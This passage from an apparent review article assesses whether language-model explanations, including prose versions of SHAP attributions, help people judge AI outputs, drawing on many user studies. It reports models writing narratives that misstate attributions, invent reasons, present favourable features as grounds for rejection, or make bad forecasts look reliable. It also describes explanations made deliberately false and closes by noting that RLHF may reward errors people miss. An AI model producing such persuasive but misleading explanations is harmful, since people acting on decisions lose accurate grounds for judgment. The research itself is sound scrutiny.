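Those gains are still larger than the 2 points for people, so the rule accounts for only part of the difference. The judges may have used the text better than people did, or they may have been more similar to GPT-4. Either way, their results can't show that explanations help people predict a model.

### Whether convincing explanations are better for prediction

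*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gave earlier evidence that explanations that sound right can mislead readers. In one example, GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca because Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people don't often eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, but it gave a false idea of how GPT-4 would answer.

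Chen and colleagues asked people to read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and judge what each one implied about the model's answers to related questions. On yes-or-no questions, the model's answer matched the implied one 77 to 84% of the time. This share, which they call precision, counts only questions for which the explanation implied an answer. The study did not compare these judgments with predictions made without explanations, so it doesn't show whether the explanations improved people's predictions.

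People also rated how plausible each explanation was. These ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.01 or 0.02, depending on the method, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none), so a reader's preference for one explanation over another was no guide to which would predict the model better. Different people's plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so the raters were not just choosing at random. The four explanations compared for each question all came from GPT models and were probably all fairly plausible. A much wider range of quality might have produced some correlation between plausibility and precision.

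In another experiment, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the wrong answer instead. The precision of these explanations was 38%, compared with 83% for explanations of its real answers. On questions with only two possible answers, people who trusted the forced explanations would have predicted the model better by guessing. This is not surprising, since the explanations justified answers that the model would not give. But an outside explainer is in much the same position when it has to explain an answer that it would not have given itself.

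*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen et al., 2025) extended the method to longer texts. Nobody can predict the exact wording of a summary, so the researchers split each explanation into separate points and had people check whether those points appeared in the model's next output. For example, if GPT-4 Turbo explained that a news summary should include the key event and any important quotations, people checked whether its summary of another article included them.

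For news summaries, 81 to 89% of the expected points appeared, compared with only 51 to 59% for medical advice. The researchers suggest that models explain general skills better than decisions that depend on detailed knowledge. A small change in a patient's account can also completely change the right advice. For example, the advice for someone with chest pain during exercise might be to warm up properly, but if they mention a new high-caffeine supplement, it may be to stop taking the supplement.

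The high score for summaries is weak evidence that the explanations helped readers. The prompt required GPT-4 Turbo's explanations of summaries to be abstract and to avoid any detail of the article. The resulting advice, such as to include the key event, fits almost any competent news summary, and readers would probably expect it without being told. The medical explanations made specific claims, which are more useful when they are right but also easier to get wrong. No one in the study predicted the outputs without an explanation, so the results can't separate what readers learned about GPT-4 Turbo from what they already knew about summaries.

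## Feature attributions rewritten as prose

A language model given a feature attribution has less to guess than one given only an input and an answer. Several research groups have built systems that turn SHAP values into prose, on the grounds that most people can't interpret the numbers. But the prose can misreport the numbers, or report them correctly and still give readers false confidence in the answer.

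### From a prediction to a story

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, applied a typical pipeline to several datasets, including German loan applications from the 1970s. It works as follows:

1. A classifier estimates how likely an applicant is to be a bad credit risk. For one applicant the estimate was 70%, well above the 25% at which the researchers treated an application as rejected.
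2. SHAP gives each feature a contribution to that estimate. A program ranks the features by the size of their contributions, whether positive or negative.
3. The program assembles a prompt containing the applicant's details, typical values among accepted applicants, the estimate, the three top-ranked features with their SHAP values, and instructions for the text.
4. A language model writes a narrative of up to 250 words.

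For this applicant, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote that the most influential factor was the length of the loan, 48 months compared with an average of around 18 among approved applicants, and that the checking account balance came second. It added that the applicant's credit history had counted in their favour.

A narrative is supposed to link the contributions into an account of causes and effects, but SHAP does not supply that account. A SHAP value shows that the length of a loan raised the estimated risk, and by how much, but not why long loans should be riskier. The language model has to add the reason from general knowledge. Martens and colleagues asked for a plausible, fluent story in their prompt, and in one example they print, GPT-4 wrote that a student's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus". Nothing in the SHAP values concerns concentration, though the claim may be true.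 Five of the 36 data scientists they surveyed objected to such additions, and one described a narrative as "postulating beyond the facts".

### How often narratives misreport the attribution

Researchers can largely automate the comparison between a narrative and its SHAP values. A second language model reads the narrative without seeing the original numbers and records each feature's stated value, the direction of its effect and its place in the ranking. A program then compares these with the originals. When *How good is my story?* (2024) tested this, the method flagged every narrative based on deliberately scrambled SHAP values. It also flagged 8 of 60 narratives that were meant to be accurate, and 7 of those 8 did contain a mistake or ambiguous wording.

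Van den Bulck and colleagues used the method on narratives that five language models wrote about 400 unfavourable decisions on loans, promotions, remedial classes and law-school admissions.

| Language model | Feature values correct | Direction of effect correct | Ranking correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
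| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Each narrative covers three main features, so the share of narratives with an error can be higher than the share of effects with one. GPT-4.1 reversed the direction of 5.6% of effects, so between about 6% and 17% of its narratives contained at least one reversed effect, depending on how often errors occurred in the same narrative. For GPT-4o mini, the share was at least 29%. Newer models probably do better, but the cheapest models made the most errors, and a company that has to explain thousands of decisions has a reason to choose a cheap one.

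In 86% of the reversed effects, the explanation presented a feature that had counted in someone's favour as a reason for the bad decision. The researchers call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, having no checking account lowered the credit classifier's estimate of risk, although it sounds like a weakness. GPT-4o mini never described this effect or two similar ones correctly, while Claude and GPT-4.1 usually did. Readers most need the SHAP values when common sense is wrong, but in these cases the smaller models' explanations often matched common sense instead of the values.

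Some groups received more of these errors than others. In data on Saudi employees, one to five years of work experience always counted in a person's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 narratives. More women than men had experience in that range, so GPT-4o mini gave the right direction for the most important feature in 37% of women's cases and 70% of men's. Withholding gender and age from the language models did not remove such gaps, because the errors came from other features.

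In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 wrote 100 narratives covering four features each, and about 30 contained at least one error. This overstates DeepSeek's usual rate, since the researchers chose the worst of four runs to leave room for improvement. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 repeatedly checked and rewrote the narratives, the number with errors fell to 3. However, in versions of the system with an extra step to make the text flow better, the ranking of features became less accurate on four of the five datasets.

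### Invented reasons and omitted features

Sometimes the numbers in the prompt do not seem to support the decision. For a third of the students a classifier assigned to remedial classes, all three top-ranked features had counted towards passing. The classifier flagged anyone with more than a 10% estimated risk of failing, and this low threshold was probably the main reason for many of these decisions. The prompt included the threshold, but instead of citing it, Mistral Large and Ministral presented strengths as weaknesses. Students who had never failed a class read sentences such as "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past".

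GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts as well. It wrote that employees with outside job offers had received few offers, then suggested that this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. It also cited students' health, even though the prompts that gave this information stated that the classifier had not used it. Health came up in 28% of its narratives about students in poor health, and nearly half of those mentions presented it as affecting the outcome.

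Omissions are harder to judge. All five language models nearly always mentioned the three features they had to explain, but limiting a narrative to three features leaves something out. In the forecast of household electricity use for November 2009, the three largest contributions make up 82% of the total, counting their sizes regardless of direction. *NEURON* (2026), which describes a system for clinical explanations, reports that its narratives covered 94% of the SHAP contributions on a similar measure. But a small contribution can matter a great deal to a reader if it comes from, say, race or postcode.

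Reassurances can also leave less room for explaining the decision. Claude told 38% of non-white law-school applicants, but 12% of white ones, that protected attributes such as race had played no role in the decision. Narratives with this disclaimer mentioned 10.7% of the lower-ranked features, compared with 23.6% for those without it.

### When the attribution itself is wrong

These checks compare the prose with the SHAP values, not with the classifier. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) point out in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* that a good explanation requires both an attribution that represents the model being explained and a language model that translates that attribution faithfully. He and Martens state that their measure assumes the attribution represents the model.

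Sundararajan and Najmi found that some versions of SHAP give credit to features that a model never uses. A narrative that blamed an applicant's postcode on that basis would pass every check against the SHAP values while misinforming the applicant about the model. Prose also makes the error harder to notice, because "your postcode counted against you" sounds like a plain fact, while a chart of SHAP values at least shows that some method produced the numbers.

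### Whether readers understand more or only feel that they do

Martens and colleagues provide the best-known evidence for these narratives, which they call XAIstories. They showed two narratives each to 66 people without data science training, who found them convincing 93.2% of the time. These readers saw a list of the features without the SHAP values, so they could judge whether a narrative sounded reasonable but not whether it was accurate. Data scientists, who also saw the SHAP values, found the narratives convincing 77.8% of the time.

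The same researchers also tested comprehension by having 68 people answer four questions about credit decisions, once with a narrative and once with a SHAP chart.

| Question | Correct with a narrative | Correct with a chart |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence best sums up the reasons for this assessment? | 83.8% | 33.8% |
| How would the decision probably change if two features rose or fell? | 64.7% | 48.5% |
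| Which statement matches the explanation? | 67.6% | 61.7% |
| Would you grant the credit? (correct = same decision as the model) | 44.1% | 44.1% |

Only the first two differences were statistically significant. The first partly reflects reading ability, because the prompt told GPT-4 to end each narrative with a summary. The second is better evidence of understanding, since participants had to say what the model would do. But each question concerned a different applicant, so some of the cases with narratives may have been easier. The study also compared narratives with a chart that many people could not read, rather than with no explanation. It therefore gives some evidence that people learn more from a narrative than from a chart, provided the narrative is accurate.

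Truss and colleagues showed 128 people seven kinds of chart used to explain models, including SHAP charts and heatmaps, with and without an explanation by GPT-5.6 Sol. Participants used five-point scales to rate their agreement with one statement about understanding the model and one about trusting its prediction. The study did not test comprehension. The explanations raised perceived understanding from 3.61 to 3.96 and perceived trust from 3.76 to 4.01. An earlier study of 63 people with explanations by GPT-4o gave similar results.

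Almost all of the rise in trust was statistically associated with the rise in perceived understanding. The researchers note that people may have understood the charts better or only felt that they did. A few factual questions could have helped distinguish the two.

The prompt also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to describe how each chart helps users and to include any accuracy improvements from the original studies. For a heatmap of a defective circuit board, it wrote that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This gives people a reason to trust the system but doesn't help them understand why the model rejected that board. Perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other.

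A small study suggests that laypeople may prefer an inaccurate narrative. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025) had 9 experts and 11 laypeople compare a language model's answers with answers from fixed templates. For explanations based on SHAP, the experts rated the language model's factual correctness at 2.35 out of 5 and the templates' at 4.55. The laypeople rated the language model at 3.29 and the templates at 3.91, a difference that could be due to chance, but still preferred the language model's answers.

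The language model made these errors because it sometimes interpreted the chart's bars in the usual way, although the researchers had flipped the axis so that positive bars pointed towards a good outcome. The result is based on only five SHAP explanations, and a technical fault prevented some participants from seeing the charts.

### Five experiments on whether narratives help

Lukassen and colleagues tested usefulness more directly, with narratives about 60 weekly forecasts of one household's electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the narratives and also served as LLM judges. In an earlier study, narratives from these two models had averaged 4.29 and 4.66 out of 5 for quality. The five experiments produced 2,730 judgments. The comparisons below are between judgments made with and without a narrative. In both cases, the judges had the forecast, the input data, the SHAP values and figures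 on the model's past accuracy. In the fourth experiment, narratives appeared only with the worked examples.

| Experiment | Judge's task | Correct without narrative | Correct with narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Estimate how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| 2 | The same, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| 3 | Predict how the forecast changes when three inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
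| 4 | Study five past forecasts, then estimate the error of a new one | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| 5 | Recognise forecasts based on false data as unreliable | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four experiments was statistically significant. The narratives may still have helped, since accuracy was slightly higher with them in three of the four. In the fourth experiment, the data are compatible with anything from somewhat lower odds of a correct answer with narratives to more than four times the odds. But differences of three or four points mean little, because judges without narratives scored 41.7% in one of the first two experiments and 45.0% in the other, with the same task and information.

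The error-estimation task was also a poor test. Judges chose among four ranges of error: below 5%, 5 to 15%, 15 to 30%, and 30% or more. A judge who always chose "5 to 15%" would have been right 48.3% of the time in the first two experiments, more often than the judges were under any condition. Judges who could not do the task with the SHAP values and accuracy figures were unlikely to improve when a narrative repeated the same information.

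This also helps to explain why Martens and colleagues found a benefit. Their participants received a narrative in place of a chart they struggled to read, while the LLM judges received a narrative in addition to numbers they could already process. Prose may help only readers who can't interpret SHAP values themselves. Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger for people, who may be more easily swayed by fluent text. It could also be smaller, because people have more to gain from having the numbers put into words.

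The first experiment gives only weak evidence that narratives cause overconfidence. Among wrong answers, average confidence on a five-point scale rose from 3.46 when judges had only the input data and forecast to 3.83 when they also had the SHAP values and accuracy figures. Adding the narrative raised it only to 3.90.

### Placebo explanations

Any text might make readers more confident, whatever it contains. Researchers can test this with a placebo explanation, such as "The model rejected this application because its score was too low."

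Lukassen and colleagues trace the idea to a 1978 psychology paper by Langer, Blank and Chanowitz on "mindless" responses to justifications that contain no real reason. They also cite Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), who found that users were as satisfied with placebo explanations of AI as with explanations they could act on. Satisfaction ratings therefore can't show that an explanation is informative. The same problem may affect the ratings collected by Martens and colleagues and by Truss and colleagues, since neither study included a placebo.

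In the second of the five electricity experiments, the placebo was a narrative written for a different week.

| What the judges received | Accuracy | Average confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No narrative | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Narrative for a different week | 45.8% | 3.90 |
| Narrative for the right week | 47.9% | 3.95 |

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, not its content, raised confidence. The evidence suggests this but does not show it. Confidence rose significantly with the right narrative (p = .002), but the rise with the swapped one narrowly missed the usual threshold of .05 (p = .051). The effects of the two narratives did not differ significantly (p = .12), but that does not establish that they were equal.

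The two judges also responded differently. DeepSeek-R1's average confidence rose from 3.62 to 3.90 with the right narrative but only to 3.71 with the swapped one, which suggests that the narrative's content mattered. GPT-4o's average stayed at 4.00 with the right narrative and rose to 4.09 with the swapped one.

The swapped narratives still described the same forecasting model and the same house. The prompt for every narrative also included the model's typical error and a request to say how much confidence the forecast deserved. A narrative for the wrong week could therefore still contain accurate advice about the model in general, which a stricter placebo would leave out.

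### A faithful account of a bad forecast

The clearest harm appeared in the fifth experiment, where the researchers gave the forecasting model false data. For weeks in the colder part of the year, they replaced the previous seven weeks' consumption figures with abnormally low ones, setting the most recent week to about 51 kWh. For warmer weeks, they used abnormally high figures and set the most recent week to about 328 kWh. Both values are outside the range of the real records.

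The model made a new forecast from the false figures, SHAP divided the forecast into contributions, and a language model described those contributions in a narrative. The judges then decided whether each forecast was reliable. They recognised 30% of the bad forecasts as unreliable without a narrative, but only 15% with one.

A narrative can be faithful and still mislead. Suppose it states that low consumption in recent weeks pulled a January forecast down. The model did respond to the low figures, but a house near Paris is unlikely to have used so little electricity in winter. SHAP values can't reveal this, because SHAP takes the inputs as given. The reader gets a correct explanation that makes a bad forecast look reasonable. Lukassen and colleagues observe that the language models could have used their general knowledge of seasons to point out the strange figures, but presented them as if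 they made sense.

The advice on reliability may have contributed too. The accuracy figures in the prompt came from normal weeks and did not apply to forecasts made from false data, so any reassurance based on them was wrong, even where the narrative described the SHAP values correctly. The experiment can't separate the effect of this advice from that of the rest of the narrative.

The average also combines very different results from the judges. DeepSeek-R1 recognised 55% of the bad forecasts without narratives and 29% with them, while GPT-4o recognised 5% without them and 1% with them.

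Narratives also reduced the share of good forecasts that the judges wrongly called unreliable, from 5.0% to 1.7%. The judges seem to have become more willing to call any forecast reliable, but not clearly worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. A standard measure of that ability, d′, compares how often a judge flags bad forecasts with how often it flags good ones, and is zero if the rates are equal. For DeepSeek-R1, d′ works out to about 1.4 without narratives and 1.3 with them.

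The shift still harms people who rely on the forecasts when the data are bad, because 85 of every 100 bad forecasts pass instead of 70. The experiment used one household and one way of corrupting its data, so it is uncertain how far this applies elsewhere. A person who pays the heating bills in such a house might notice a winter week of 51 kWh more readily than GPT-4o did.

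## Whether readers can tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones

The language models that judged the electricity forecasts became more willing to call any forecast reliable after reading narratives, but not clearly worse at telling good forecasts from bad ones. Similarly, a person who accepts more of a model's answers after reading explanations may have become better at recognising right answers, or may only have become more willing to accept any answer.

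Trust is an attitude, which people usually report on a rating scale. Reliance is behaviour, such as approving a loan because the model recommended it. Discrimination means accepting the model's right answers more often than its wrong ones. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) separates trust from reliance and notes that explanations can increase reliance without improving the decisions people make with the model's help.

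Suppose two loan officers each see 100 of a model's answers, of which 80 are right. Both accept 90% of the right answers, but the first also accepts 90% of the wrong ones, while the second accepts only 40% of them. The first officer relies on the model more, accepting 90 answers compared with 80, but does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones at all. The second officer's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Both might still rate their trust in the model as 5 out of 7, in which case the ratings would not show this difference.

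False trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, is 20% for the first officer and 10% for the second. This figure also depends on how often the model is right. If 95 of the 100 answers were right, the first officer's false trust would fall to 5%, even though the officer decided the same way and the gap between the acceptance rates was still zero.

### Trust ratings and behaviour

How much people say they trust an AI only weakly predicts how much they rely on it. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 298 participants to imagine working in a university's student support office and judge whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave them advice, which was wrong for four of the students. The correlation between participants' trust ratings and how often they agreed with the AI was 0.25, so differences in stated trust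 accounted for about 6% of the differences in agreement. Participants who thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust but relied on the AI about as much as others.

People may agree with an AI because they reached the same answer themselves, which would weaken the correlation between agreement and stated trust. About half of the participants had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so the researchers could count how often they changed their minds when the AI disagreed. They did so 35% of the time, and this rate correlated no better with stated trust than agreement did. Imprecise measurement may still partly explain the weak correlations, since 15 decisions give only a rough idea of a person's habits.

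The participants could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones. They agreed with 73.3% of the predictions and got 73% of the final decisions right, which implies that they accepted about 82% of the right predictions and 51% of the wrong ones. However, they rejected about as many right predictions as wrong ones, so they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every prediction.

Half of the participants also saw an explanation, which listed three features from the student's record. It had no significant effect on how many wrong predictions they accepted. A simple program, rather than a language model, picked the features that best supported the displayed prediction, even when the prediction was wrong. Fluent prose might have had a stronger effect. Trust ratings were slightly higher with explanations among people who had answered first (3.34 compared with 3.20 out of 5) and slightly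 lower among people who had not (3.09 compared with 3.25). A study that measured only trust could have concluded that explanations raise it or that they lower it, depending on which of these procedures it used.

Stated trust can also fall without a clear change in behaviour. *PaperTrail* (2026) tested an interface that links claims in a language model's answers about research papers to the supporting evidence. The 26 participants trusted the model significantly less when they used the interface, but their reliance on the model did not change significantly. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest change in reliance.

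In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more used its explanations somewhat more (a correlation of 0.26) and the underlying evidence somewhat less (−0.29). One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A high trust rating may therefore be a sign that people are checking less.

*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measures reliance instead of stated trust, because critics consider rating scales unreliable and prone to bias. Measuring reliance is a better way to find out what people do, but it does not show whether an explanation has helped, since the first loan officer would score higher than the second.

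### Trust in deliberately false explanations

Trust ratings may also be too insensitive to detect bad explanations. In *Why Would You Suggest That?*, Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024) asked 99 people to imagine they were reporters choosing headlines with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the suggestions in 11 styles. Some came with no explanation, some with an ordinary one, and some with one that the researchers had told the model to make false.

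When participants rated each response separately, including on whether they trusted the assistant, the average was close to 4 out of 5 and did not differ significantly between the styles (p = 0.60). When they ranked several responses side by side, they placed the false explanations below the ordinary ones, but above a response that gave no reasons and just stated that the model had thought carefully.

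The ratings do not prove that people trusted false and ordinary explanations equally. Even adding an explanation made no significant difference to the ratings, so the scale may not have picked up anything the researchers varied. They also assumed that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they could not check. A headline has no single right answer, so the study concerns whether people notice a false account of the model's reasons, not whether they notice wrong answers. It does suggest that people notice more when they can compare explanations, which users who receive one reply at a time cannot do.

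### An experiment with exam problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* directly measured whether people could tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones. Each participant judged eight of DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from the advanced entrance exam for India's institutes of technology. Half of the eight answers were wrong. The participants were high-school graduates, who could probably follow an explanation of the problems but not solve them. They earned an extra 25 cents for each correct judgment, so they had a reason not to accept every answer.

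The experiment had three more groups of 25 people, besides the one that saw only the answers and the one that also saw DeepSeek V3's one-sided arguments that the answers were correct. The first of the three saw V3's reasons for and against each answer. The second saw R1's own written reasoning in full, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning by GPT-4o mini.

| What readers saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Gap |
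|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| R1's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |

People who saw only the answers could barely tell the right ones from the wrong ones. The one-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8 points.

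### How one explanation both helps and harms

Whether this trade is worthwhile depends partly on how often the model is right. Let p be the share of the model's answers that are right. A reader judges correctly by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, so:

reader's accuracy = p × (acceptance of right answers) + (1 − p) × (1 − acceptance of wrong answers)

With the rates from the experiment, this becomes:

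- answers only: 0.604p + 0.458(1 − p)
- one-sided explanation: 0.740p + 0.420(1 − p)

The explanation changes accuracy by 0.136p − 0.038(1 − p), which is positive whenever p is above 0.038/0.174, or about 22%.

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Reader's accuracy, answers only | Reader's accuracy, one-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47.3% | 45.2% |
| 50% | 53.1% | 58.0% |
| 90% | 58.9% | 70.8% |

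Nearly every model people would consider using is right more than 22% of the time, so a test that measured only accuracy would show that the explanation helps. For example, if a model gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones, readers with explanations accept about 122 more right answers and 4 more wrong ones. Readers as a group are more accurate, but the people who act on those 4 wrong answers are worse off because of the explanation.

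Accuracy also counts both kinds of mistake equally, but a lender may lose far more on a loan that defaults than on a good customer it turns away. If half of the model's answers are right, the one-sided explanation does more harm than good once accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If 90% are right, accepting a wrong answer would have to be more than 32 times as harmful.

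The 22% threshold is uncertain because it depends on the small rise in acceptance of wrong answers. Given the number of judgments, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 18. If the true rise were 10 points, the threshold would be 42%. If there were no rise, the explanation would improve accuracy for any model that is ever right. The calculation also assumes that readers would accept the same shares of right and wrong answers from a better model. People who used a model that was right 90% of the time would probably learn to accept more of its answers, and they would benefit, since accepting every answer would make them right 90% of the time instead of 70.8%.

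### Whether only two-sided explanations improve discrimination

The figures in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* do not support its conclusion that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces are "persuasive but not informative" and that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers was wider in all four groups that saw more than the answer, and it was as wide with R1's full reasoning as with the two-sided explanation. All four groups also did better on d′, a measure that allows for people's general willingness to say yes. It works out to about 0.2 for answers alone, 0.4 for the one-sided explanation and the summary, 0.5 for the two-sided explanation and 0.6 for the full reasoning.

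The group that read summaries and the group that read R1's full reasoning both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw just the answers, though the paper also describes the two-sided group as the only one that did. The summary group accepted 66.0% of right answers and 51.0% of wrong ones. The full-reasoning group's acceptance of wrong answers was only 0.2 points lower than that of people who saw just the answers.

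The paper's introduction says that one-sided explanations and reasoning traces increased false trust. But in the results, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, for people who saw only the answers. It was 43.9% with the one-sided explanation, 43.6% with the summary, 41.9% with the full reasoning and 40.9% with the two-sided explanation. A footnote attributes the high figure for answers alone to readers' limited knowledge. That is reasonable, but it also means that the explanations gave readers some information for judging the answers.

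Readers given the two-sided explanation accepted the fewest wrong answers, an advantage that would matter most where accepting a wrong answer does the most harm. The sample is too small to establish that this advantage is real. Readers with the two-sided explanation accepted wrong answers 11 points less often than readers with the one-sided explanation, but if the two explanations were equally good, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in eight. A difference at least as large as the one between their gaps, 20.8 and 16.0 points, would arise by chance about six times in ten. The widening from 6.2 to 20.8 points could also be chance, which would produce a change at least that large about 14% of the time. These estimates treat every judgment as independent, but each person made eight of them, so the real uncertainty is greater.

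The improvement with one-sided explanations is no better established. The experiment does provide evidence against the simple view that such explanations push people towards "yes" regardless of the answer. Earlier studies that the paper cites fit that view better. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right, and Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on language models' answers, right or wrong.

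Participants also said whether each text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found R1's full reasoning helpful and 35.6% when they did not, but they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared with 66.7%). Helpfulness ratings would therefore have been a poor way to choose among these texts. Finding the reasoning helpful may not have caused the errors, because participants gave this rating after judging the answer, and some may have called the reasoning helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

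### What readers already know

Before seeing each answer, the participants in the exam study said whether they could solve the problem. The effect of the one-sided explanation differed with their replies:

| Reader's own view of the problem | Judged correctly, answers only | Judged correctly, one-sided explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer immediately | 80.0% | 76.9% |
| Might solve it given more time | 47.4% | 61.0% |
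| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 51.2% |

People who knew the answer gained little from an explanation. Those with partial knowledge gained the most, perhaps because they could follow the argument well enough to notice some of its faults. Few people claimed to know an answer immediately, so the figures in the first row are especially uncertain.

Fan and colleagues provide more evidence on the role of readers' own knowledge, though they measured stated trust rather than whether people accepted answers. Their 205 participants each rated 40 answers to exam-style questions, and 30 of those answers were wrong. When people relied on the explanation, they trusted right and wrong answers almost equally, but when they relied on their own knowledge, they trusted right answers more. People gave the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, for both right and wrong answers. They cited their own knowledge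 for 25% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones.

The difference came mostly from right answers. Trust in these averaged 4.59 out of 7 when people relied on the explanation and 5.76 when they relied on their own knowledge. For wrong answers, the two averages were almost the same (4.53 and 4.47), possibly because people who cited their own knowledge in support of a wrong answer were often mistaken about the subject, and the AI's answer matched their mistake.

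Trust also depended on the difficulty of the question. On easy questions, it averaged 3.69 for wrong answers and 4.98 for right ones. On hard questions, people trusted wrong answers slightly more than right ones, by 0.2 points. The results for different subjects were just as uneven:

| Subject | Trust in wrong answers | Trust in right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
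| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |
| Social sciences and law | 3.92 | 5.04 |

In medicine and business, a reader who followed these feelings of trust would have done worse than one who ignored them. Fan and colleagues suggest that readers can spot gaps in a chain of reasoning, but that explanations in fact-based fields can sound authoritative even when the answer is wrong. This agrees with the LSAT experiment, where the question contained what readers needed to check an argument. But the questions differed between subjects, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the pattern.

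Younger participants distinguished less between right and wrong answers than older ones did. The difference in trust between right and wrong answers was 0.14 points for people aged 18 to 24 and 1.07 for those aged 65 or over, though the oldest group was small. People who had trusted AI before the study rated wrong answers higher than others did, but they also had one of the largest differences, rating wrong answers 4.61 and right ones 5.78. People can therefore trust AI highly and still distinguish well between right and wrong answers, which is another reason to measure the two separately.

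### Whether the style of the explanation caused the trust

Fan and colleagues varied the reasoning, evidence, tone and layout of the explanations. The most trusted ones generally read like the work of a careful expert, with a neutral tone and the kind of evidence readers expect in the field. Explanations that used flattery or emotional appeals were usually trusted less. The researchers conclude that persuasive framing can preserve people's trust when an answer is wrong.

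Their experiment cannot show that framing had this effect. They define the effect as the difference in trust between a styled explanation and a plain one, but they compared wrong answers with right answers, both explained in the same range of styles. No group saw the wrong answers with plain explanations. Readers who couldn't tell that an answer was wrong might have trusted it just as much with a plain explanation, or with none.

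The ranking of styles is also uncertain. If the researchers spread the ratings evenly across the 126 combinations of reasoning, evidence, tone and layout, each combination received about 65, only 16 of them for right answers. With so few ratings for each of so many combinations, chance alone would put some combinations nearly a point above the average. The largest reported difference in favour of wrong answers was 0.91 points. The broader pattern, that a neutral tone did better than flattery, is more credible because it draws on many more ratings.

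Trust fell only slowly over the session, from about 4.9 to 4.5, although three-quarters of the answers were wrong. Participants who repeatedly gave low ratings to wrong answers tended to trust the next answer less. But this may partly be because some people were more sceptical than others throughout, and so gave longer runs of low ratings.

### A study that reported a large benefit

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found a much larger improvement with explanations in *LLM4Trust*, which used language models to estimate how far one member of an online network trusts another, based on ratings between other members. Twenty volunteers answered 12 such questions, once without help and once with a language model's step-by-step reasoning. With the reasoning, accuracy rose by 28.97% and confidence by 24.73%.

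The study does not separate the questions that the language models got right from those they got wrong. This matters because the models were right only about 67% of the time on a larger sample from the same network, which would mean four wrong answers on the 12 questions. Without explanations, a volunteer might get four of the eight questions the models got right and two of the four they got wrong, for a total of six. With explanations, the volunteer might get seven of the eight but only one of the four. The total would rise to eight even though the volunteer did worse on the questions the models got wrong.

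The researchers removed the models' final answers from the explanations to encourage volunteers to read carefully. This may have made the volunteers work through the reasoning, which could have helped them notice mistakes. But people can often tell where step-by-step reasoning is heading before it ends, so some volunteers may have simply adopted the model's answer.

The volunteers did not already know how to estimate trust in a network, so the explanations may also have taught them how to do the task. For example, a volunteer might learn that a chain of recommendations is only as strong as its weakest link, and could then apply this rule correctly even where the model had misapplied it. That would be a real benefit, but to detect it, the researchers would need to report both accuracy and the rise in confidence separately for the model's right and wrong answers. Each question also appeared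 twice in the same questionnaire, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing it again.

### Whether training on human approval makes errors harder to spot

RLHF, which trains a model on people's ratings, may be one cause of convincing errors. It can reward mistakes that people fail to notice, which would make wrong answers harder for readers to tell from right ones.

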